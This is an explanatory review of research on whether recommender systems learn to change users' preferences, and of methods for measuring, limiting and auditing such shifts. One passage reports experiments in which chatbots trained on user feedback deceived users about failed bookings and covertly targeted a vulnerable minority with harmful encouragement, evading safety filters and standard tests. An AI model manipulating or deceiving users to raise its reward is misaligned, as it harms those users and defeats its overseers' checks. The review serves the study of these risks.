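With left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users had become much more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same phases with more extreme users who had not appeared in training. It did not use this strategy on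 the centrist user, whose preferences it could not change in a way that increased clicks.

The arithmetic explains why provoking pays. Without provocation, a user who clicks allied posts with probability 0.4 gives 12 expected clicks in 30 steps. Suppose instead that the system first shows $k$ opposing posts, which the user clicks with probability 0.1, and that these raise the probability for allied posts to 0.75. The expected number of clicks is then

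$$0.1k + 0.75(30-k) = 22.5 - 0.65k$$

This exceeds 12 for any $k$ up to 16. A shorter session leaves less time to recover the cost:

| Posts in session | Expected clicks without provoking | Expected clicks with $k$ provoking posts | Largest $k$ that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 22.5 − 0.65k | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.5 − 0.65k | 5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.75 − 0.65k | 0 |

If a user needs eight provoking posts to reach 0.75, showing them raises the total from 12 to 17.3 in a session of 30 posts but cuts it from 4 to 2.3 in a session of 10. A myopic recommender would never show them, however long the session.

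An opposing post can also increase total clicks when its effect on the user is small. The first opposing post loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the user would have clicked an allied post with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. In a session of 30 posts, this loss is recovered if the post raises the user's probability of clicking each of the 29 later posts by about 2.6% (from 0.4 to a little over 0.41). In a session of 10 posts, the rise must be 8.3%. In a session of 300, a rise of 0.25% is enough if it lasts for the whole session.

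Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a baseline that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then used only the one that had performed best. The baseline earned similar rewards. They find this troubling because the learner kept arriving at the provoking policy even though a safer one would have earned about as much. But the baseline's ten random posts included about three from the opposing side, so it also gained from some accidental provocation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward the learner would have lost by never provoking anyone.

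The study used basic Q-learning because it provably converges towards the best policy, which the deep-learning versions used in industry may not find. The result shows that provoking users was worthwhile for the recommender in this simulation, but leaves open whether a large commercial system would discover that strategy among millions of items.

### Incentives in systems meant to be myopic

Some large systems, such as X's published ranker and Kuaishou's OneRec, appear not to reward future engagement, so changing their users' preferences would seem not to increase their reward.

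*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines changes in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users want or by changing who uses the service, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive to cause a shift *present* if the shift would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn to cause it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does cause it. Engineers often rely on a myopic algorithm to keep a present incentive from being revealed, but the paper showed that this protection can fail.

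One of their tests was a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next one by a full point. A learner with a discount factor of zero ignores future rewards, so it should never cooperate, and simple learners passed the test. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still had a discount factor of zero, because selection favoured learners whose earlier choices had put them in a good position.

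Q-learning sometimes failed without any such selection, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the reward for having cooperated the round before, and it wrongly credited that reward to its current choice.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a topic always increased users' interest in it, and users came back more often when they liked what they saw. Selection among 20 learners improved prediction accuracy sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. As in the polarisation simulation, the researchers had built the shifts into the environment, so the simulation measured how much selection amplified them.

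Platforms do something similar when they test several versions of a ranker and keep the one that brings the most people back. Each version serves the same users throughout the test, so it scores better if it changes them in ways that make them more likely to return. These tests could therefore favor rankers that shift preferences even without reinforcement learning, although a test of a week or two would capture only shifts that happen quickly.

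Preferences can also shift when the system has no incentive to change them. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models people's tastes as moving towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Tastes and items are arrows of length 1, and a user's affinity for an item is 1 when the two arrows point the same way. If each showing moves the user's taste by a step of 0.1 times their current affinity, repeating an item with an initial affinity of 0.5 raises the affinity to about 0.83 after 10 showings and 0.97 after 20. Repeatedly showing any item the user mildly likes will eventually make it a favourite, so a recommender can do very well without planning ahead.

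Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, likewise found that both myopic and reinforcement learning recommenders pushed simulated users towards one set of preferences, but the myopic one did so less. Reinforcement learning did 35% worse on their measure of unwanted shifts. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation with a training method that removes the incentive to control preferences. The drift slowed but did not stop, because an accurate recommender still keeps showing people the same topics. Evidence that a feed has changed its users' tastes is therefore not enough to show user tampering.

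### How much recommendations change people

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence against large preference shifts. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 US participants in total, using real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. A balanced system recommended two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted system recommended three that agreed with the video just watched and one that opposed it. Participants answered questions about their attitudes a week before and immediately after watching, and the researchers scored their answers from 0 (most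 liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted system raised the share of liberal videos in what liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points, and lowered it for conservatives by 12. But the system offered more videos from one side, so random choice alone would have produced a difference of about 12 points. These figures therefore do not show that anyone's tastes had changed.

Attitudes hardly changed. The only significant effects were in the third experiment, where the slanted system made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The first three experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than those that stayed equally extreme.

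These results are also some evidence against the response that Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, in which opposing views push people further towards their own side. If people responded that way, the balanced system should have polarised liberals and conservatives more than the slanted one, because it recommended more opposing videos to them. The experiments found no sign of this, and the one significant result among conservatives was in the opposite direction. But participants chose their own videos and tended to favour their own side, so many saw little opposing material.

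Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof for claims about algorithmic polarisation "has shifted". That is reasonable for claims that recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people, but less convincing for user tampering, because participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, the recommendations were not personalised, and no learning algorithm was searching for what would change each person most. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. The experiments also covered only two political issues, and a feed might change someone's taste for celebrity gossip more easily than their views on guns.

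According to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, randomised changes to the ideological mix of live feeds often have little effect, while changes to the amount of animosity have a measurable effect in the short term.

In the model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users can prevent the system from shifting their opinions by deliberately deciding when to consume recommended content. This protects users who notice that the feed is influencing them, so it helps least against slow changes.

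### Which changes would raise engagement

Even if feeds change people, the changes may not increase the recommender's reward. Making people more predictable, the usual explanation for how a recommender gains, is not enough by itself, because a system rewarded for clicks gains nothing from being certain that a user will ignore everything. Narrowing people's tastes can also reduce reward. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, in which case a long-horizon recommender would do better to keep their interests broad.

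Carroll and colleagues give two better reasons to expect some preference changes to be profitable. A platform has more content for some tastes than for others, so it can satisfy a football fan for longer than someone who likes medieval bookbinding. Strong preferences can also produce more engagement than mild ones. Both reasons are plausible, but neither implies that the user is worse off. A feed could turn a casual viewer into a keen cook, creating a strong preference that it has plenty of videos to satisfy, without harming the user. Predicting harm requires the further claim that some of the most profitable changes are ones people would reject on reflection.

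### Finding and targeting susceptible users

A system also has to discover which preference changes increase its reward. This may be difficult because preferences are hidden and change slowly, and each recommendation has a small effect among many other influences. In the earlier calculation, with a horizon of 300 posts, a rise of a quarter of one percent is enough for provocation to increase total reward, but such a small effect is hard for a learner to detect. Large platforms, however, have far more data than academic researchers, and Kuaishou reports retention gains as small as 0.05%.

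Experiments with language models suggest that a system trained on user feedback can learn to target exploitable users even when they are rare. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most users rewarded good advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this group was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

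Safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety training data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up to 75% of the total. In a travel-booking setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the targeting of the 2%.

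Such targeting would be very hard to see in an experiment that measures averages. If a feed moved 2% of people by half of Liu and colleagues' attitude scale and left everyone else unchanged, the average would move by 1% of the scale, too little for their experiments to detect reliably.

The chatbot results carry over to feeds only in part. Like the chatbots, feeds learn from users' responses, and they have detailed records from which to identify susceptible people. But a chatbot can compose a message for one person, while most feeds choose among existing posts, and the simulated users in the chatbot experiments were language models. More importantly, the therapy chatbot received its reward after a single reply. It exploited a weakness the users already had and did not need to change their preferences. This result supports the claim that a system can learn to find and target a vulnerable minority,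 but it provides little evidence about whether a system would learn to make people vulnerable.

A second setting comes closer to user tampering. The chatbot advised people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and their later ratings depended on how their choice turned out. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. However, the researchers had arranged for the harmful choice to turn out well for the user in the short term, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Training over as many as 10 steps did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two steps, because training became unstable. Williams and colleagues expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments do not show this.

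### Evidence from deployed recommenders

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". There still appears to be no public measurement of user tampering in a deployed recommender. Researchers have continued to run simulations. In one, described in Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), the designer rewards the system for moving users' political beliefs. Sparr says the work is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now.

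The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders would have difficulty finding it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points to the secrecy of most ranking systems and the perverse incentives companies face in demonstrating manipulation. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments with real users tend to be short and subject to platforms' policies, while simulations depend on their assumptions.

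*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder over time for people to change their preferences. It used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit and had access to only part of the data that Amazon's system uses. Even a clear rise in Barrier-to-Exit would not establish user tampering, since a myopic recommender that became better at matching past purchases could also cause it.

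*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from the new behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. A live recommender can therefore prolong a temporary change in behaviour. But the campaign started this change, so the study does not show a recommender learning to start one itself.

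A platform could test for that more directly by randomly assigning users to a short-horizon or long-horizon version of the same recommender for several months. It would then give everyone the same feed and compare what the two groups chose. A lasting difference would show that the longer horizon had changed people's preferences, and the logs could show whether the system had given up clicks early on to bring the change about.

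## Measuring and limiting changes in preferences

An experiment can show that a feed changed its users' preferences, but not whether the change was wrong. For example, few people would object if a music app kept adding jazz to a user's feed until she loved it. Many would object if a feed made a user steadily angrier about politics. Opinions would differ about a user who used to watch all kinds of films and is now content to watch only heist films. Designers who want to prevent harmful preference shifts need a criterion that separates such cases, preferably one that a computer can apply.

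### Which influences are wrong

One candidate is intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* defines a system as having intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition gives odd results in the three cases. A long-horizon recommender that promoted jazz because jazz fans listen for longer would have intent, while a myopic ranker that made someone angry by maximising replies would not. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a system based on its designers' aims or its foreseeable effects, much as the law treats negligence. That would cover the angry user, but only if someone has already decided that his anger is a harm. Intent does help predict what a system will do next, since a system that plans how to influence users can look for another way to do so when engineers block one.

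Many definitions of manipulation instead require concealment, because people cannot consent to, or easily resist, an influence they are unaware of. But few users know how their feeds work, so all three changes are about equally hidden. Manipulation can also be open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips.

It seems more promising to ask whether the influence bypassed the person's reflection. However, few people come to love jazz through reasoning, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that a definition of this kind might count a story that plays on the emotions as manipulation. Anger can also result from careful thought, for instance after reading accurate reports about a corrupt mayor.

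Later regret is easier to measure because researchers can ask users about it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, counts regret only if it is about values the user adopted under the chatbot's influence. It excludes regretting an action only because it turned out badly, and changing one's values after learning that a factual belief was wrong.

Regret is good evidence that a change in preferences was bad, but its absence is weak evidence that the change was harmless, because a sufficiently thorough change leaves the person with no regret. A man who has become angry may think his anger is justified, and someone who has become a fan of heist films may have no complaints.

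*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) offers a more demanding standard, in which authenticity is partly a matter of acting on desires one endorses on reflection and partly a matter of understanding oneself. Other people can help to create such desires. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and doesn't realise that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. By this standard, a love of jazz can be authentic even if a feed produced it.

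Brown adds that recommendations are most useful when people know the reasons for them. This suggests asking whether someone would endorse a change in their preferences if they knew how it came about and what they might otherwise have come to like. The heist fan might not mind learning what he had stopped seeing, or he might be dismayed. Platforms' logs do not contain the answer, so engineers have looked for measures they can compute instead.

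### Estimating preference shifts before release

The 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues compares a recommender's effects with a few "safe shifts", preference changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. It flags any recommender whose effects differ greatly from these, so the designers don't have to define which shifts are bad.

The method must first infer users' preferences, which the logs don't record. It represents a user's tastes and each item as lists of numbers, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get the item's value to that user. It assumes that users choose among the items they are offered with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick what they like best. For example, a user offered one item worth 0.9 and another worth 0.5 picks the better one about 60% of the time if $\beta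 = 1$, and 83% of the time if $\beta = 4$. A neural network estimates a user's current tastes from the items they were offered in the past and the ones they chose. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the logs.

The same network can then simulate how users would respond to a new policy before any real user encounters it. The policy picks a list, the program draws a choice based on the user's estimated tastes, and the network uses the history, now including that choice, to estimate the user's next tastes. Repeating these steps gives an estimate of how the policy would change users' tastes over time. Because the old recommender has already influenced existing users, Carroll and colleagues also describe how to estimate the tastes people had when they joined and start the simulation from those.

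The last step compares the simulated tastes with those the user would have had under a safe shift:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, and $u_t^{\pi}$ and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ are the user's preferences under that policy and under the safe baseline. Suppose the user picks item (1, 0). With preferences of (0.9, 0.1) under the policy, the item is worth 0.9 to them. With preferences of (0.5, 0.5) under the safe baseline, it would be worth 0.5, so this step adds 0.4 to the distance. The total is large when users like what they pick mainly because the policy has changed their preferences.

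Contributions can be negative and cancel out, so this is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the same example, item (0, 1) would contribute −0.4. The formula also leaves out changes in tastes unrelated to the items the user picks. If the heist fan lost his love of documentaries but liked heist films as much as before, the loss would add nothing.

Carroll and colleagues took users' initial preferences and "natural" preference shifts as safe baselines. Natural shifts are ideally those that would occur if users knew about all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. The researchers approximated these with the shifts that would occur under a recommender that picks at random. They then trained "penalised" policies to maximise the value of users' choices, measured by their current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally.

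| Value of what users picked, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy produced the most engagement, but its users picked items they would have considered worthless under their original preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced the policy's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but platforms celebrate gains of half a percent and are unlikely to accept it voluntarily. The penalised policies' high totals show that the training worked, since it maximised that same total, but not that users were better off.

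All the users were simulated. They started with similar tastes, and the researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a long-horizon policy would have something to exploit. The figures in the table also come from tests in which the program had an exact model of how users' tastes changed.

When the researchers used a model trained on 7,500 simulated histories instead, it still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised policy's total at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A platform could therefore use such a model to choose between policies, but might approve a harmful one if it relied on a fixed pass mark.

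Real users would pose a further problem, because some click on posts to argue with them. A somewhat inaccurate choice rule did little harm in the simulation, but these users don't follow the rule at all. The method would count their clicks as evidence that they like the posts.

### Removing the incentive

Engineers can also try to avoid rewarding a recommender for changing users' preferences. The simplest way is to train it only on each user's next response, but selecting among competing versions of the system can reintroduce the incentive to change preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that shortening the time horizon used in training can also make matters worse.

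In one of their examples, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the conspiracy content at first, so the system loses 100 points at the first step, but it gains 100 at every later step. The system gains points overall only if it looks at least three steps ahead, so a myopic recommender would not try to change Bob's preferences this way.

A longer horizon helps to reduce clickbait, however. Clickbait damages users' trust later, so only a long-horizon recommender learns to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

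*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* keeps the long horizon and proposes rewarding a system for the effects of its actions, except for effects that work by changing a "delicate" part of the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call preferences delicate because it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them.

In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into the river. The path-specific method calculates the value of every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way round.

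In a feed, the training program would calculate future clicks as if the user's preferences had followed some baseline course. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, it would then use the original click probability of 0.4 instead of 0.75 for the clicks after a provocation, so the recommender would only lose clicks by provoking users.

The method removes the system's incentive to change people, but it can still change them by accident. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated news feed, even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that. For example, the posts that a user finds most interesting might also radicalise them.

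A recommender trained this way can also benefit from damage it did by accident. If the agent in the example happens to knock the person into the river, it then takes the short path. Similarly, a feed that unintentionally made someone angrier could then recommend content that appeals to that anger.

The method is even harder to apply to real users. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects the method depends on, because nobody can observe how a person would respond to one feed if they had the preferences they would have developed under another. Engineers must therefore rely on simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but allowed the system to build users' loyalty, a choice that a critic of compulsive use might dispute.

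### Holding preferences steady

Dean and Morgenstern propose rewarding a recommender for keeping users' tastes close to where they started. Always showing the item closest to a user's taste does not achieve this, because in their model the taste moves to that item and stays there.

Mixing items can work better. Suppose two items lie 30 degrees to either side of a user's taste, and the recommender picks between them at random. Their pulls on the user's taste cancel out on average, so it stays roughly where it was, and the user still gets items with an affinity of 0.87 out of 1.

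The mixture fails to preserve the user's original taste if the items are too far apart. Under random recommendations, tastes in this model drift towards the direction with the highest average squared affinity for the items shown. With two items, one 30 degrees to each side of the original taste, that average is 0.75 for the original taste and 0.25 for the direction at right angles to it, so the user keeps the original taste. At 60 degrees the two figures swap, and the user's taste drifts until they like one item and dislike the other. With two items, the limit is 45 degrees between each item and the original taste.

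The mathematical guarantee therefore requires a varied catalogue. It also assumes that people become less sensitive to recommendations over time and that the recommender knows their initial tastes. Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender could in principle work out those tastes from users' reactions to sufficiently varied items, but they leave the case of noisy reactions to future work.

Keeping preferences as they were when users joined would be a poor goal for many users, even if a system could do it perfectly. It would prevent a listener from discovering jazz, and it would keep people angry if they were angry when they joined. People also change without any manipulation, and many of these changes are good, as when someone reads the news and corrects a false belief.

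### Asking people which changes they want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no analysis of causes can tell welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones, and that a recommender must learn people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) to do so. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure likes a film but wishes they didn't. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and a system that held preferences steady would leave that wish unfulfilled.

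They propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content but not about its effect on them. The recommender could also show users which preferences it had inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether these were right.

This handles the jazz case well, but it requires predicting how one item will affect one person, and average effects are hard to detect even in experiments with thousands of people. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then obtain their consent.

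A question about preferences can influence the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two rates contain the same information. A platform chooses the wording of its own questions, and it would probably get more agreement by asking "Would you like to discover jazz?" than by asking "May we change your taste in music?"

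### The missing baseline

Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts and the path-specific method both depend on an estimate of how users' preferences would have developed otherwise. No one can observe this, and it is not clear what "otherwise" should mean. A random recommender is not a neutral baseline, because its effects depend on what people have posted. If half the posts on a platform are angry, about half of a random feed will be angry too. Leaving the platform is not neutral either, because someone who leaves will read or watch something else and talk to friends who still use it.

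Some newer work avoids the problem by assuming a baseline. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their "innate" preferences. This is a reasonable way to study resistance to a feed, but if people construct their preferences through experience, as Kanwal and Tran argue, they may have no innate taste in jazz or politics to protect.

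Knowing the baseline would still leave open whose judgment should count when a person changes. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the reward depends on the user's state of mind as well as on what happens. The same feed can then be good according to one version of a person and bad according to another. They examined eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them. Six of the eight differ mainly in whose preferences they use:

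| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | The system gains by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The user's final preferences | Any manipulation is acceptable if the user ends up satisfied |
| The user's initial preferences | The system holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| The preferences the user would have had without the system | The system cannot aim to help people develop better ones |
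| One version that the designers consider correct | The designers decide what people should want |
| Every version the user could become | The system may have to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues argue against trusting a user's earlier self just because the feed has not yet influenced it. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but will hate the life once he becomes one. A system that served only his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was.

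The mathematics does not determine whether the earlier or the later Bob is right. If Bob's example involved jazz records instead of conspiracy theories, with the same numbers, it would describe a man who hated jazz until he learned to love it through an app, and many people would side with the later Bob.

The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal. It allows a policy only if every version of the user that could come about considers it at least as good as having no system. Suppose the listener's present self values a plan to introduce jazz at −5 and her future self values it at +50. The rule forbids the plan, but would allow it if her present self were indifferent. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. The rule also lets versions of a person created by manipulation veto a policy, so a conspiracy theorist could block a feed that would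 help him stop being one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful policy passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

Later work tends to accept that systems will influence people and looks for ways to judge that influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences but might ignore illegitimate ones, and that telling the two apart requires understanding what caused each change. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how people's preferences develop, so that those preferences remain coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation.

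This is more realistic than trying to leave people untouched, but it gives whoever runs the system more responsibility for deciding how its users should develop. A company that earns money from engagement has a conflict of interest in making that decision.

Platforms can avoid part of the baseline problem by comparing two recommendation policies directly. A platform could give two groups of users different feeds for several months, then have each group try the other's feed and judge both. If both groups preferred the same feed, the platform would have a good reason to choose it, even without knowing how anyone's tastes would have developed naturally. If each group preferred its own, the platform would know that the feeds had changed users' preferences, but not which change was better.

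## Users' control over what they see

If users could direct their own feeds, designers would not have to judge every change in people's preferences. This requires user agency in the sense of effective control, which means that users can realistically act to bring in more of what they want, or keep out what they don't want, for as long as they like.

Feeling in control differs from having control. A button that does nothing may reassure people, and a feed may respond to someone who never notices. Adding settings does not help if none of them does what the user wants. Control also does not guarantee freedom from manipulation, since someone could choose every video they see and still have tastes that the feed shaped. Conversely, a fixed list of the day's top stories might manipulate nobody, but its readers cannot change what it shows.

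### Whether a user can reach an item

*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) defines two computable measures that capture part of users' control over what they see. An item is reachable for a user if the system would recommend it after some change the user is allowed to make, such as re-rating old films or reacting to new ones. A user's recourse is the share of unseen items they can reach, and availability is the share of the catalogue that at least one user can reach.

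Suppose a recommender describes each user by two numbers, their taste for comedy and their taste for cooking, and each video by how much comedy and how much cooking it contains. It scores each video by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, then shows the user the video with the highest score.

| User's tastes | Comedy video (1, 0) | Cookery video (0, 1) | Mixed video (0.4, 0.4) |
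|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The mixed video never comes first. With tastes $a$ and $b$, neither of them negative and at least one above zero, its score is

$$0.4(a+b) \le 0.8\max(a,b) < \max(a,b)$$

and one of the other videos always scores $\max(a,b)$. Someone who loves both subjects would enjoy the mixed video, but no amount of liking and skipping will bring it to the top. Only a user with negative tastes could get it first: at (−1, −1) it scores −0.8 and the others −1. If the video were (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would come first for anyone whose weaker interest was more than two-thirds as strong as their stronger one.

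Real feeds show several items at once, which makes each item easier to reach, but far more items compete for those places. Dean and colleagues trained models on 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the MovieLens website. When the model described each film by 16 numbers, about 60% of films were available to users who had rated fewer than 100. With 256 numbers or more, about 99% were. These figures are minimums, because the test counts a film only if a user whose tastes matched its numbers exactly would see it. Films that failed this test tended to have fewer and lower ratings, and the feedback loop is likely to keep them hidden.

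More detailed models also require more input from users. To be certain of reaching every available film, a user must control the ratings of as many sufficiently different films as the model uses numbers to describe each film, which is 16 in the smallest model and 512 in the largest. When users could only react to five new films, they had more recourse with the smaller models. They also had slightly more recourse when the five films were random than when they were the five with the highest predicted ratings. Reactions to similar items carry similar information, so users have few ways to steer a feed of near-identical videos toward something else.

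Many recommenders choose partly at random, so Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a probability. The maximum reachability of item $i$ for user $u$ is the highest chance of a recommendation that any allowed action $a$ can produce:

$$\rho^*(u,i) = \max_{a}\, P(\text{system recommends } i \text{ to } u \mid a)$$

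The lift is the highest chance a user can give an item of being recommended, divided by its chance when the user does nothing strategic. If a user can raise a film's chance from 1% to 20%, the lift is 20. A feed that picks at random from 100 films gives each one a 1% chance whatever the user does. Any of the films could be recommended, but the lift is 1 because the user has no control.

Curmei and colleagues prove that a platform can make every item reachable without spoiling its predictions. In the example above, the platform could give each video a third number, 0 for the comedy and cookery videos and about 0.82 for the mixed one, and start every user's third number at 0. All the scores stay the same, but feedback can now raise a user's third number. Once it passes about 0.24 for the user with tastes (1, 1), the mixed video comes first. The proof assumes that users can react to enough varied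 items and give ratings of any size, which no real app allows.

Users' control also depends on the type of model. In a matrix factorisation model, which works like the example, the correlation between a film's average rating and its availability fell from 0.87 to 0.57 when users did everything they could to reach less favoured films. In a model that predicts ratings from a user's ratings of similar films, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.94, so users could not have corrected that model's bias towards well-rated films.

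### Asking what would have happened

Reachability is one of several counterfactual measures of how recommendations would change if something about the user or the data were different. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, explain that an Instagram user who sees only dog videos may want nothing else, or may have tried for weeks to get rid of them. The feed looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing what happens when the user behaves differently.

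One proposed version of reachability limits how many changes a user can make, for example to five ratings. The proposal also includes measuring the average result of random changes as well as the best possible result. The average is a useful correction because maximum reachability assumes a user who knows exactly which actions will work.

Stability measures how much a user's recommendations change when the records of a limited number of other people are altered and the user's own record stays fixed. If a handful of strangers can redirect someone's feed, that person has little control over it, and an organised group could exploit this. Measuring stability requires running the recommender on altered training data, which outsiders cannot do on a commercial platform, but they can create accounts and vary what those accounts do.

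### Tests of real controls

The best-known audit of a platform's controls is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), which used data that 22,722 volunteers shared about their use of YouTube. The data covered almost 568 million recommended videos over about seven months, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022). Mozilla used a machine learning model to estimate which later recommendations resembled the ones people had rejected. Engadget reported that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

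A year later, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found almost the opposite for the last of these buttons. The study used automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic and then tried a single method of removing that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average.

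YouTube may have changed between the two studies, but differences in their design probably explain much of the gap. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and did nothing to contradict it. Mozilla's volunteers were ordinary users, who might reject one video about a celebrity and watch another the same evening. The 11% is therefore closer to what people get in practice, though a determined user can achieve something closer to the 88%.

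The most careful recent audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app. It copied them by replaying one account's viewing record to TikTok's servers under another account's name. Copies with the same history could then behave differently, which is as close as an outsider can get to a counterfactual.

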